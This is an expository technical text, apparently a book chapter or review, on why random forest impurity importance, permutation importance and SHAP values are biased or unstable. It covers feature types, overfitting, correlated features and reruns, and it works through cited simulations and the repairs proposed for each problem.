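At a node with *n* rows, a continuous feature whose values all differ has *n* − 1 possible cuts, and a binary feature has one. An unordered feature with *k* categories, such as occupation, has 2^(k−1) − 1 possible cuts, because any group of categories can go to the left. That makes 7 cuts for four categories and 511 for ten. Since the algorithm keeps the best cut, a feature with more possible cuts has more chances to score well by luck.

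Suppose a node has four rows, two with outcome 1 and two with outcome 0, so its variance is 0.25, and it can be split on either a binary or a continuous feature, both unrelated to the outcome. The binary feature divides the rows two and two. A third of the time this separates the outcomes perfectly, for a gain of 0.25, and otherwise it gains nothing, so the average gain is 0.083. The continuous feature puts the rows in a random order, which can be cut in three places. A third of the time the middle cut separates the outcomes perfectly. In every other order, cutting off the single row at one end still gains 0.083, so the best cut gains 0.139 on average. Any one of the three cuts alone would average 0.083, the same as the binary feature, so the extra gain comes entirely from picking the best of three. When both features are considered for this node, the continuous one has the higher gain two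 thirds of the time, the binary one has the higher gain two ninths of the time, and they tie in the rest.

More data makes this bias worse. *Just Add Noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that if no feature has any relation to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split falls on a continuous feature tends to 1 as the number of rows grows. Each new row adds a possible cut to a continuous feature, while the number of cuts for a categorical feature stays fixed. In trees of limited depth whose nodes all keep a fixed share of the data, the continuous features end up with all the importance.

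### A simulation with five kinds of feature

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues measured the effect in whole forests. They generated datasets of 120 rows with a binary outcome and five features. X₁ was continuous, and X₂ to X₅ had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one case no feature had any relation to the outcome, and in the other only X₂ did. They repeated each case 1,000 times.

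With no signal, all five features should score the same, but the average impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories. In the other case, X₂ did carry signal. In the strongest version, the outcome was 1 for 30% of the rows in one of X₂'s categories and 70% in the other. X₂'s average importance was still only slightly higher than with no signal, and the score completely failed to single it out. A cruder score, which counts how often the trees split on each feature, also failed.

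Permutation importance was right on average but unreliable in any single run. When no feature was predictive, every feature's score averaged about zero, but the score for X₅, which has 20 categories, varied much more from run to run than the scores for features with fewer. Strobl and colleagues explain that trees split on such a feature more often and nearer the top, so shuffling it changes the predictions for more rows, and chance can raise or lower the accuracy more. An analyst with only one dataset can't average over a thousand runs, and may well find a useless feature with 20 categories ranked first.

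Strobl and colleagues recommend using a conditional inference forest instead. At each node, the algorithm first tests every feature for an association with the outcome, adjusting for its number of categories, and only then looks for the best cut on the feature with the strongest result. The table gives the share of runs in which X₂ had the highest permutation importance.

| Rate of outcome 1 in X₂'s two categories | Ordinary forest | Conditional inference forest |
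|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would find X₂ 20% of the time, so the ordinary forest did no better than guessing when the signal was weakest. A signal that weak is hard to find in 120 rows by any method, but the conditional forest found it almost twice as often as the ordinary forest with the same amount of data.

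The conditional forest achieved these rates only after a second change, to how each tree samples its rows. A bootstrap sample repeats some rows and omits others. This exaggerates accidental associations, especially for features with many categories, because each category has few rows. Collecting more data does not help, since the bootstrap sample grows with the dataset. Drawing 63.2% of the rows without replacement removes the effect.

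The bias also made predictions worse. With the strongest signal, the ordinary forest misclassified 40% of new rows and the conditional forest 34%, while a rule that used only X₂ would have misclassified 30%.

Impurity importance also favours common genetic variants over rare ones, although both have the same number of possible values, as Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) point out in *The revival of the Gini importance?*. One likely reason is that often nobody in a small node carries the rare variant, so the node can't be split on it. Strobl and colleagues are therefore slightly too generous when they consider the scores of ordinary forests unaffected if all the features are continuous or all have the same number of categories.

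### Where the leftover noise goes

A related problem affects features that do carry a signal. Li and Melikechi consider the outcome Y = X + Z + ε, where X is continuous, Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and ε is random noise. All three are independent and have variance 1. X and Z contribute equally, with no interaction to make the division ambiguous, so each should get half the importance.

With enough data, the tree splits on Z first, because that lowers the variance by 1, while the best cut on X, through the middle of its range, lowers it by only 2/π, or about 0.64. Z is then constant in both groups, so the tree cannot split on it again. If the tree keeps growing until every leaf is pure, it has to remove the remaining variance of 2 by splitting on X, although half of that variance is noise. The shares of total importance therefore tend to 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Z.

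X's advantage grows as the outcome gets noisier. If the noise had a variance of 4, X's share would be 5/6. Even with the original noise, a binary feature that contributed 1.5 times as much variance as X would rank below it, with an importance of 1.5 compared with 2 for X.

The theorem leaves out a random forest's random draw of rows and random choice of candidate features, so Li and Melikechi also simulated forests on 200 rows with 25 continuous and 25 binary features. Five features of each kind were relevant. They scored each ranking by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. With independent features and linear effects, the ordinary forest scored 0.80. A forest would still score 0.75 if it ranked the features perfectly within each kind but placed all the continuous features above all the binary ones. The ordinary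 forests did regularly place all 25 continuous features first.

Their remedy is to code the categories as whole numbers and add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every value. Each column then has as many possible cuts as a continuous one. The size of the noise hardly matters as long as the categories do not overlap, because a tree uses only the order of the values. In the simulation, the AUC rose to 0.94, and to 0.96 with fresh noise for every tree. On 51 public datasets, the added noise left prediction errors essentially unchanged.

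In the example with X and Z, both shares now tend to 1/2, but the scores still include noise. The importances of fully grown trees add up to 3, the variance of Y, so X and Z get 1.5 each, and a third of that is noise. The comparison between the features is fair, but an irrelevant feature would still get a positive score.

Li and Melikechi started by using forests to predict whether 306 patients with bladder cancer would survive for 18 months, based on the patient's age, the stage of the cancer and 423 measurements of small RNA molecules. Stage is an established predictor of survival, but it has only three levels in these data. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, stage had a median rank of 36 out of 425 in the ordinary forest and 1 with added noise.

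Credit data show the same pattern. Li and Melikechi added a shuffled copy of every column to a German dataset with 3 continuous and 17 categorical features, then ran a selection procedure designed to keep false selections to at most 10%. Using importances from an ordinary forest, the procedure selected 6.7 of the useless copies on average, including all three continuous ones. It selected none of the copies when they added noise to the categories.

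### Memorised noise

Overfitting also inflates impurity importance. It often occurs together with the bias by feature type, but the two have different remedies. The scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* separates them by adding two useless columns to data on the Titanic's passengers. A forest predicts who survived the sinking from these columns and features such as sex, age and fare. One added column contains random numbers that all differ, and the other contains three random categories.

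The forest predicted every training row correctly and 81.4% of the test rows. Impurity importance ranked the random numbers among the most important features and scored the random categories much lower. The gap between the two columns is the bias by feature type. Both scored above zero because the forest overfitted, using both columns to memorise passengers.

Permutation importance gave both random columns scores close to zero on the test rows, where sex and passenger class ranked highest. Both random columns scored clearly higher on the training rows. The analyst therefore has to use rows that the forest has not seen, because shuffling alone does not protect against memorised noise.

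When scikit-learn's developers required at least 20 rows in every leaf, training accuracy fell to 81.0%, test accuracy rose to 83.2%, and the random columns scored lower on both sets of rows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove a bound that explains why larger leaves help. If the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones, their expected total impurity importance is at most

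C · d · log(np) / m

where *n* is the number of rows, *p* the number of features, *d* the greatest depth of a tree, *m* the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf, and *C* a constant. For a given depth, doubling the minimum leaf size halves the bound. Fully grown trees, with as little as one row per leaf, are the worst case.

Larger leaves shrink the scores of all useless features but don't necessarily make them equal. Li and Melikechi's proof that continuous features receive all the importance applies to shallow trees with large nodes, where there is little memorised noise to divide among the features.

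### What the repairs correct and what they cost

Conditional inference forests correct the choice of feature at each node, but they take longer to compute. On a dataset of 876 rows and about 40 features, Strobl and colleagues needed 4.8 seconds for a conditional forest and 0.2 seconds for an ordinary one, and Li and Melikechi call the method prohibitive even for moderate numbers of features. It also did badly on the bladder cancer data, where cancer stage got a median rank of 40.5, slightly worse than in the ordinary forest. The correction can also be partial. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) uses a test to pick each feature, but still searches all of that feature's thresholds and scores each split by its reduction in impurity. The paper says that many-valued features keep some of their advantage.

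Held-out rows correct for memorised noise only if the analyst uses them in the right way. Li and colleagues show that a feature's impurity importance in a tree equals the average, over the training rows, of the outcome times the feature's Saabas contribution. This contribution is the change in the expected output at the splits on that feature. Their corrected score keeps the contributions from the training rows but takes the outcomes from the out-of-bag rows.

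Suppose a useless cut divides a node's training rows into two halves with average outcomes of 0.8 and 0.2, around an average of 0.5. The contributions are +0.3 and −0.3, and the cut's score is 0.09. Among the out-of-bag rows, the difference may by chance be reversed, with averages of 0.4 and 0.6. Recomputing the impurity on these rows would still give the cut a score of 0.01, because any difference between the two halves counts as a gain. The corrected score is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.03. Over many useless cuts, the positive and negative scores tend to cancel. The method takes about as long as making predictions for the out-of-bag rows.

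Nembrini and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. Their method gives every feature a shuffled copy, which has the same values but no relation to the outcome, and lets the trees split on the copies as well. A feature's score is the total gain from splits on the feature minus the total from splits on its copy. Earlier versions doubled the dataset and grew hundreds of forests, but this one grows a single forest and takes little longer than ordinary impurity importance. However, some of that forest's splits are on shuffled data, so an analyst would not want to use it for predictions.

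Permutation importance on test rows corrects both problems on average, without any change to the forest. It does not remove the run-to-run variation that Strobl and colleagues found, it is slow with very many features, and shuffling has its own problems when features are correlated. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting the results, which shows how much of the variation comes from the shuffling.

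Two experiments compare several of these methods by AUC. Li and colleagues used 1,000 rows and 50 features with between 2 and 51 values each. They chose the five relevant features from the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. The first column of numbers shows their results for a binary outcome and trees with leaves as small as one row. The second column is from Li and Melikechi's simulation with independent features and linear effects, which includes a correction by Zhou and Hooker that also compares training and out-of-bag rows.

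| Score | Li and colleagues | Li and Melikechi |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | – |
| Nembrini and colleagues' correction | 0.56 | – |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Li and colleagues' correction | 0.76 | – |
| Noise added to categories | – | 0.94 |

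An AUC of 0.12 is far worse than a random ranking, which would score 0.5. Permutation importance did no better than random because the forest's predictions were already poor, so shuffling a relevant feature could reduce accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues found that permutation importance improved when the signal was stronger. How the fixes rank against each other also depends on the settings. When *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* repeated the experiment with 3 candidate features at each node instead of 10, permutation importance scored 0.65 and Nembrini and colleagues' correction scored 0.68.

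Each of these experiments favours the method its own authors proposed, so the differences among the better repairs deserve little weight. The gap between these repairs and plain impurity importance is much larger. An analyst has good reason to use both added noise, which makes features comparable, and held-out rows, which make memorised noise visible.

### Whether SHAP values inherit the bias

SHAP values do not use impurity, but they still have some of the same bias. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation and found that mean absolute SHAP also gave higher scores to the continuous feature and those with many categories, though the bias was smaller than with impurity importance. On the 50-feature test, Loecher's earlier paper reported an AUC of 0.66 for SHAP and 0.10 for impurity importance.

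Loecher also trained a forest on the Titanic data with the passenger's ID number as a feature. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, well ahead of passenger class. Randomly reassigning the IDs barely changed the spread of their SHAP values, confirming that the IDs carried no information about survival.

In the first sense of importance, the SHAP value for this passenger's ID is right, because the forest split on the ID and so the ID changed the passenger's predicted chance of survival. The earlier paper describes such scores as a violation of missingness, the property that gives absent features a value of zero, but that is too harsh on SHAP because the ID was not absent. The bias arises when the trees choose their splits, and any method that describes those trees accurately will reproduce it. A reader would be wrong only to conclude that ID numbers help to predict who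 survives.

Loecher's correction computes two SHAP values for each row and feature, one from a forest that trained on the row and one from a forest that did not. The two values agree closely for informative features but are almost unrelated for useless ones. In a simulation with 240 rows, the first set of values accounted for 91% of the variance in the second for the informative X₂, and for 5% or less for each of the other features. For each feature, Loecher fits a line through the origin to the pairs of values and multiplies the feature's SHAP values by the slope. This shrinks the values for useless features towards zero and leaves those for X₂ almost unchanged.

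The shrunk values are better evidence about which features carry a signal, but they no longer describe what the forest did. Loecher can rescale them to add up to the prediction again, but this moves the credit taken from the ID number to features that did not produce that part of the prediction. Someone who has to explain why this forest gave passenger 42 this score should report the original values, even though they give credit to the ID number.

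*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each original SHAP value and warning readers how far it could move if a few more rows with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves of the trees. If 20 of the 60 rows in a leaf have outcome 1, the leaf's output is 0.333, and one more row can move it only to between 0.328 and 0.344. A leaf with a single row of outcome 1 has an output of 1, and one more row could lower it to 0.5. A feature that gets most of its credit from tiny leaves, as an ID number is likely to, would therefore have a wide interval around its SHAP value.

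## Correlated features and how a feature is left out

SHAP and permutation importance both compare how a model behaves with and without a feature. The feature's absence can be simulated in several ways. The choice of method matters little when features are independent, but it can determine which feature appears important when they are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together or in opposite directions.

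### Four ways to leave a feature out

Permutation importance shuffles the feature's column, while marginal and conditional SHAP fill in values from background rows. If *f* is the model, *x_S* the values of the known features and *B* the filled-in values, the two versions of SHAP are

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, B) over all background rows

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, B) over the rows that match x_S on the features in S

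The analyst can also delete the column, train a new model on the rest of the table, and see how much accuracy falls.

Suppose feature x₂ is an exact copy of feature x₁, and both have a mean of 0. The trained model uses only x₁, so f = x₁. In the row to explain, both features equal 2, so the model's output is 2 above its average.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
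| x₁ = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the marginal version, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, learning either feature reveals the other. The feature learned first gets the whole 2 and the other gets 0, so each gets 1 when averaged over the two orders. Conditional SHAP therefore credits x₂, even though the model never uses it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example with two binary features.

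For the other two methods, suppose the true outcome equals x₁ in every row and has a variance of 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, while shuffling x₂ has no effect. A model retrained without one of the two features can use the other and still predict perfectly.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, for this row | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, for this row | 1 | 1 |
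| Shuffling, rise in squared error | 2 | 0 |
| Retraining, rise in squared error | 0 | 0 |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal SHAP and shuffling show which column this model uses. Retraining without the column shows how much predictive power the table would lose. Conditional SHAP shows how much someone could infer about the output from the column's value, whether or not the model uses that column.

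The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and the average of the two make the same prediction for every row that can occur. Marginal SHAP gives 0 and 2 to x₁ and x₂ for f = x₂, and 1 and 1 for the average. Conditional SHAP gives 1 and 1 for all three models, because it depends only on their outputs for possible rows.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal average by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that later attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were a mistake.

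The argument for the marginal average is causal. It separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. A person's income and spending may share causes, but an analyst can change the income entry without changing the spending entry, and only the entries cause the output. To measure the effect of the income entry, the analyst sets it to a value and lets the other entries vary as they usually do. The average output is then the marginal average. *Observing* a high income also changes what the analyst should expect the spending entry to be, so the conditional average mixes the effect of the income entry with the effects of other entries. The argument requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because it uses only the causal link from the program's inputs to its output.

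In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero values to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if a rule forbids a model from using a feature, an auditor who relied on conditional SHAP could wrongly conclude that the model had used it.

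Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional SHAP can break down when it is computed directly from the rows of the table. If every value in a row is unique, as is likely with continuous features, then knowing any one feature identifies the row. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so averaged over all orders, the features get equal values whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten values identical. An analyst can avoid this by counting nearby rows as matches, but the values then depend on how near a row must be to count. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with the values from a single reference row. With a reference of 0 for both features, this gives 2 and 0 in the copied-feature example.

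The case for conditional SHAP starts from the fact that marginal SHAP evaluates the model on rows that cannot occur. Since x₂ always equals x₁, the model f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ gives the same output as f = x₁ for every possible row. A regression on two nearly identical columns can produce weights like these. For the row (2, 2), the output is 2, but marginal SHAP gives 22 and −20. These values are accurate about the formula, but they describe what the model would do if x₁ and x₂ differed, which never happens. Conditional SHAP gives 1 and 1, as it does for f = x₁.

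*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal methods give too much weight to a model's algebraic structure and too little to the statistical structure. *shapr* (2025), which presents conditional SHAP software, says a model's outputs for implausible combinations of feature values have "little practical relevance". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites a more formal argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues can answer that the marginal average is also a proper expectation, but one that follows an intervention instead of an observation.

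In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think that supporters of marginal SHAP and supporters of conditional SHAP are right about different uses. They reject Kumar and colleagues' view that having two versions is a flaw in SHAP. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model reached its output, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" and suits someone who uses the model to study the world.

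Their example of the first use is a model that predicts loan defaults from data on a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. However, this follows almost directly from the definitions. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default, so a marginal SHAP value on that scale equals the change from setting a feature to its average. Janzing and colleagues' simulations have a similar limitation, because they score both versions against the exact marginal values of a linear model.

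For the second use, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, marginal SHAP gives the right one no credit. Conditional SHAP spreads credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP's at every cutoff.

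Switching to the elastic net, a related regression, helped about as much. It tends to keep correlated features together, so its marginal SHAP values already spread the credit among them. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours. That calculation was easier than most because it assumed normally distributed features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and that the analyst has to approximate it.

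Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health-survey data to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still gave importance to BMI, because BMI is correlated with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were a sensitive one such as ethnicity, the same calculation could reveal that the model's outputs vary with it because other features are correlated with it. Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor could correctly report this, but would be wrong to say that the model used the omitted feature.

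The marginal version is the better default for explaining a deployed model because it always assigns zero to any column the model doesn't use. It is less trustworthy when features are so closely related that most of the filled-in rows are impossible, as in the example with 22 and −20.

### Rows that cannot occur

Shuffling has the same weakness. In a table of loans, the amount borrowed largely determines the monthly repayment. If an analyst shuffles the amounts, a loan of £200,000 may end up next to a repayment of £90. A forest still makes a prediction for this row, since every row reaches a leaf in each tree, but the leaf's average comes from loans that are very different from this one.

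*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) states the problem in its title. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) cites it for the point that a forest can predict badly in regions without training data, which distorts the importance scores.

The effect is easy to calculate for a copied feature. Let the outcome be a fair bit, 0 or 1, that equals x₁. A forest with only this feature predicts perfectly, and shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 0.5. Now add the copy x₂ and suppose that half the trees split on each. After x₁ is shuffled, the two features differ in half the rows. No such row occurs in the training data, and the forest outputs 0.5 for it because half the trees predict 0 and half predict 1. The squared error is 0.25 in these rows and 0.125 overall, so each feature scores 0.125. The copy has reduced the score of x₁ from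 0.5 to 0.125, although x₁ predicts the outcome as well as before.

The scores depend on the model's outputs for impossible rows, so someone who controls the model can change the explanation by altering those outputs, without changing the predictions for real cases.

### What permutation importance estimates under correlation

Bénard and colleagues worked out what permutation importance converges to as the data grow, on the assumption that every combination of feature values can occur. With squared error, Breiman's version tends to the sum of three terms:

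- the explained variance that would be lost if the model had to do without the feature, which is what retraining measures;
- the variance that the feature contributes when it varies independently of the others;
- a remainder that is zero for independent features, increases with dependence, and has no clear interpretation.

For example, let the outcome be X₁ + X₂, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The first term is the variance of X₁ that remains once X₂ is known, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The second term is 1 and the third is 0.81, for a total of 2. If the features were independent, the terms would be 1, 1 and 0, and the total would again be 2. Permutation importance therefore can't show whether X₁ is nearly redundant, as in the first case, or irreplaceable, as in the second.

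How much this matters depends on the purpose. Bénard and colleagues distinguish between finding a small set of features that predicts well and ranking all the influential features for an expert to study. If two influential features are strongly correlated, the first purpose requires dropping one and the second requires keeping both. In an additive model, Breiman's score converges to twice the variance of the feature's own term, whatever the correlations, so it suits the second purpose quite well, but it suits neither purpose when there are both correlations and interactions.

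The common software packages do not all estimate the same quantity. Scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on test rows, and its score has the same limit as Breiman's. The randomForestSRC package also offers a version that measures the forest's error on out-of-bag rows. This version lacks the second term, so it would give 1 instead of 2 in the example.

To estimate the first term alone, Bénard and colleagues propose the Sobol-MDA, named after the Sobol indices used to divide up variance and after "mean decrease accuracy", another name for permutation importance. When a row reaches a split on the feature in question, the method sends it down both branches instead of shuffling the feature's values, so the row can end up in several leaves. The prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that reach the same set of leaves. This approximates a tree grown without the feature.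 The score is the resulting rise in the forest's out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of the outcome. The method needs only one forest, whereas the computation required to retrain without each feature in turn grows with the square of the number of features.

The test uses 3,000 simulated rows with five features. When X₃ is positive, the outcome depends on the product of X₁ and X₂, whose correlation is 0.9. When X₃ is negative, it depends on the product of X₄ and X₅, whose correlation is 0.6. The table gives the exact share of variance lost without each feature and two estimates of that share. Breiman's score is divided by twice the outcome's variance to put it on the same scale.

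| Feature | Exact share lost | Sobol-MDA | Breiman's permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| X₄ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| X₅ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| X₁ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| X₂ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Permutation importance ranks X₁ and X₂ well above X₄ and X₅, even though X₁ and X₂ are each easier to replace. In theory, X₁ and X₂ should score even higher, at 0.64. Bénard and colleagues attribute the shortfall to extrapolation, because shuffled rows often land in parts of the input space where the strong correlation leaves no training rows.

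A harder test had 1,000 rows and 200 features in five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group. Only one feature in each group affected the outcome. Sobol-MDA ranked those five features in the top five places 90% of the time, the randomForestSRC version of permutation importance did so 33% of the time, and Breiman's version never did. A method that retrained the model without each feature in turn also never succeeded. In theory it measures the right quantity, but it had to split the data several times, which made its estimates too noisy.

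The Sobol-MDA still does not show which features a forest relies on. Two copies of the most important feature would both score close to zero, because either can replace the other. An analyst who uses it to select features has to either remove them one at a time, recomputing the scores after each removal, or score correlated features as a group.

### A test with 50 correlated features

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation matters at a realistic level. They generated two kinds of dataset with 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and the other with features correlated about as much as in typical credit or economic data. The median absolute correlation in the second kind was about 0.20, with a few much stronger correlations. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the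 features plus noise.

They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They compared each ranking with the order of the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

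When features were independent, the rank correlation for the top ten features was close to 1 for every method. When features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose into the top ten.

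Cickovic and Serafino compare the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted models did. Their test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the methods make it harder to see what drives a model. Suppose a forest relies on a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a real driver. A SHAP ranking that puts this feature near the top describes the forest correctly, but the test counts it as an error.

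For a linear regression, a feature's mean absolute marginal SHAP value is the size of its fitted weight times the feature's average distance from its mean, even when features are correlated. If these values rank the features differently from the true weights, either the regression estimated the weights inaccurately or some features vary more than others. In both cases, the SHAP values still describe the fitted regression correctly.

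The experiment does show that one ranking from one dataset is weak evidence about what really drives the outcome, even when the true relationship is linear and the dataset has 50,000 rows. This matters to anyone who treats the scores as evidence about the world, a practice Ragodos and colleagues found in business research.

### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

When two features carry nearly the same information, a tree's choice between them can depend on tiny differences in the data or on the random seed. The choice hardly affects the predictions, but it changes the SHAP values, just as they differ between the models f = x₁ and f = x₂.

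Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that gradient boosting amplifies such accidents. If the first tree splits on A and not on its near-copy B, it removes part of the signal that both carry. The next tree corrects only the remaining errors, so both features are less useful to it, but according to the paper these errors slightly favour A. This advantage builds up over thousands of trees, and A ends up with most of the importance.

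Their most direct test used a group of five equally relevant features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the most important feature's share of the group's total importance kept growing. When they averaged the SHAP values of separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

They also measured how well the rankings agreed across 50 repetitions, again by rank correlation. In the simulations, each repetition drew new data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups. For the three real datasets, they kept the data fixed and only retrained the models. The table compares the ordinary practice of tuning several models and explaining the best one with two ways of averaging over separately trained models. One trains 30 models that differ only in their random seeds. The other, which Caraker and colleagues call DASH, trains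 200 models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones, and selects up to 30 that use the features differently.

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The gain in the simulation is small, but the breast cancer result is striking. Those data have 30 features, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9, largely because the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus measure nearly the same thing. An analyst who retrained the model with another random seed could easily get a very different ranking from the same patients. A random forest was far more stable on these data, with a score of 0.922. Its trees are built independently, so using a feature in one tree doesn't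 make later trees more likely to use it.

The first-mover explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In the simulations, one boosted model with about 15,000 trees had the least stable rankings, which Caraker and colleagues take as strong evidence for the explanation. But this model was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 against 0.973 for DASH, and it predicted worse than the others. The gap did widen as the correlation rose, to 0.927 against 0.977. Averaging over many models also reduces random variation of any kind, so the success of averaging does not show what causes the instability.

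SHAP values averaged over retrained models may not describe any one of those models. If half the retrained models are f = x₁ and half are f = x₂, their marginal SHAP values for the row (2, 2) average to 1 and 1, the same as the conditional SHAP values. These averages are a better guide to which features carry information. But if a lender uses the model f = x₁, the values 2 and 0 correctly explain its decision for that row, and the other models it might have trained are irrelevant to the applicant.

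### Different explanations from the same model

Rankings can change even without retraining the model. Kernel SHAP and similar methods that work with any model sample the background rows, and often the sets of features too, so a second run can give different values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such methods five times on the same trained model, each time with 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP tutorials.

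The results were least stable for a neural network designed for tabular data. Across all pairs of runs for each case, the top three features differed in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the datasets and in 49% on the fourth, which contains 45,000 borrowers. On that dataset, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. Rankings also changed for some confident predictions. The SHAP values themselves moved little, but many were so close together that small changes reordered the features.

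On the two small datasets, retraining the model with a new seed generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones it generally changed them less. Conditional SHAP also gave different top features in some runs on the diabetes data.

On the borrower data, increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Replacing the background rows with a few representative cluster centres makes the results look stable with much less computation, but it changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three computed with cluster centres differed from the top three computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random rows. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the results are accurate. TreeSHAP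 doesn't need to sample feature sets for forests and boosted trees, but its marginal version still depends on which background rows the analyst supplies.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs, with the range of each feature's value and rank and how often it reached the top three. Their example is a loan applicant to whom the model gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the amount of credit, existing loans and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the rank of existing loans varied from 2nd to 11th, and no feature reached the top three more than three times. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

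## Explanations need features that people understand

A SHAP value can be exact and stable from run to run and still explain very little if the reader doesn't know what the feature means. A borrower can make sense of "income lowered your score by 0.1" but not of "x12 lowered your score by 0.1". *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model, even a simple regression, is only as interpretable as its features.

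### What a correct score leaves out

If each pixel is a feature, SHAP divides a model's output for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels among 50,176 features. A value of +0.002 for a pixel on a dog's ear shows that the pixel mattered slightly, but not whether the model responded to the colour of the fur, its texture or the outline of the ear. The same pixel may show grass in the next photograph, so a global score such as mean absolute SHAP shows which parts of the frame tend to matter, but not what the model responds to there.

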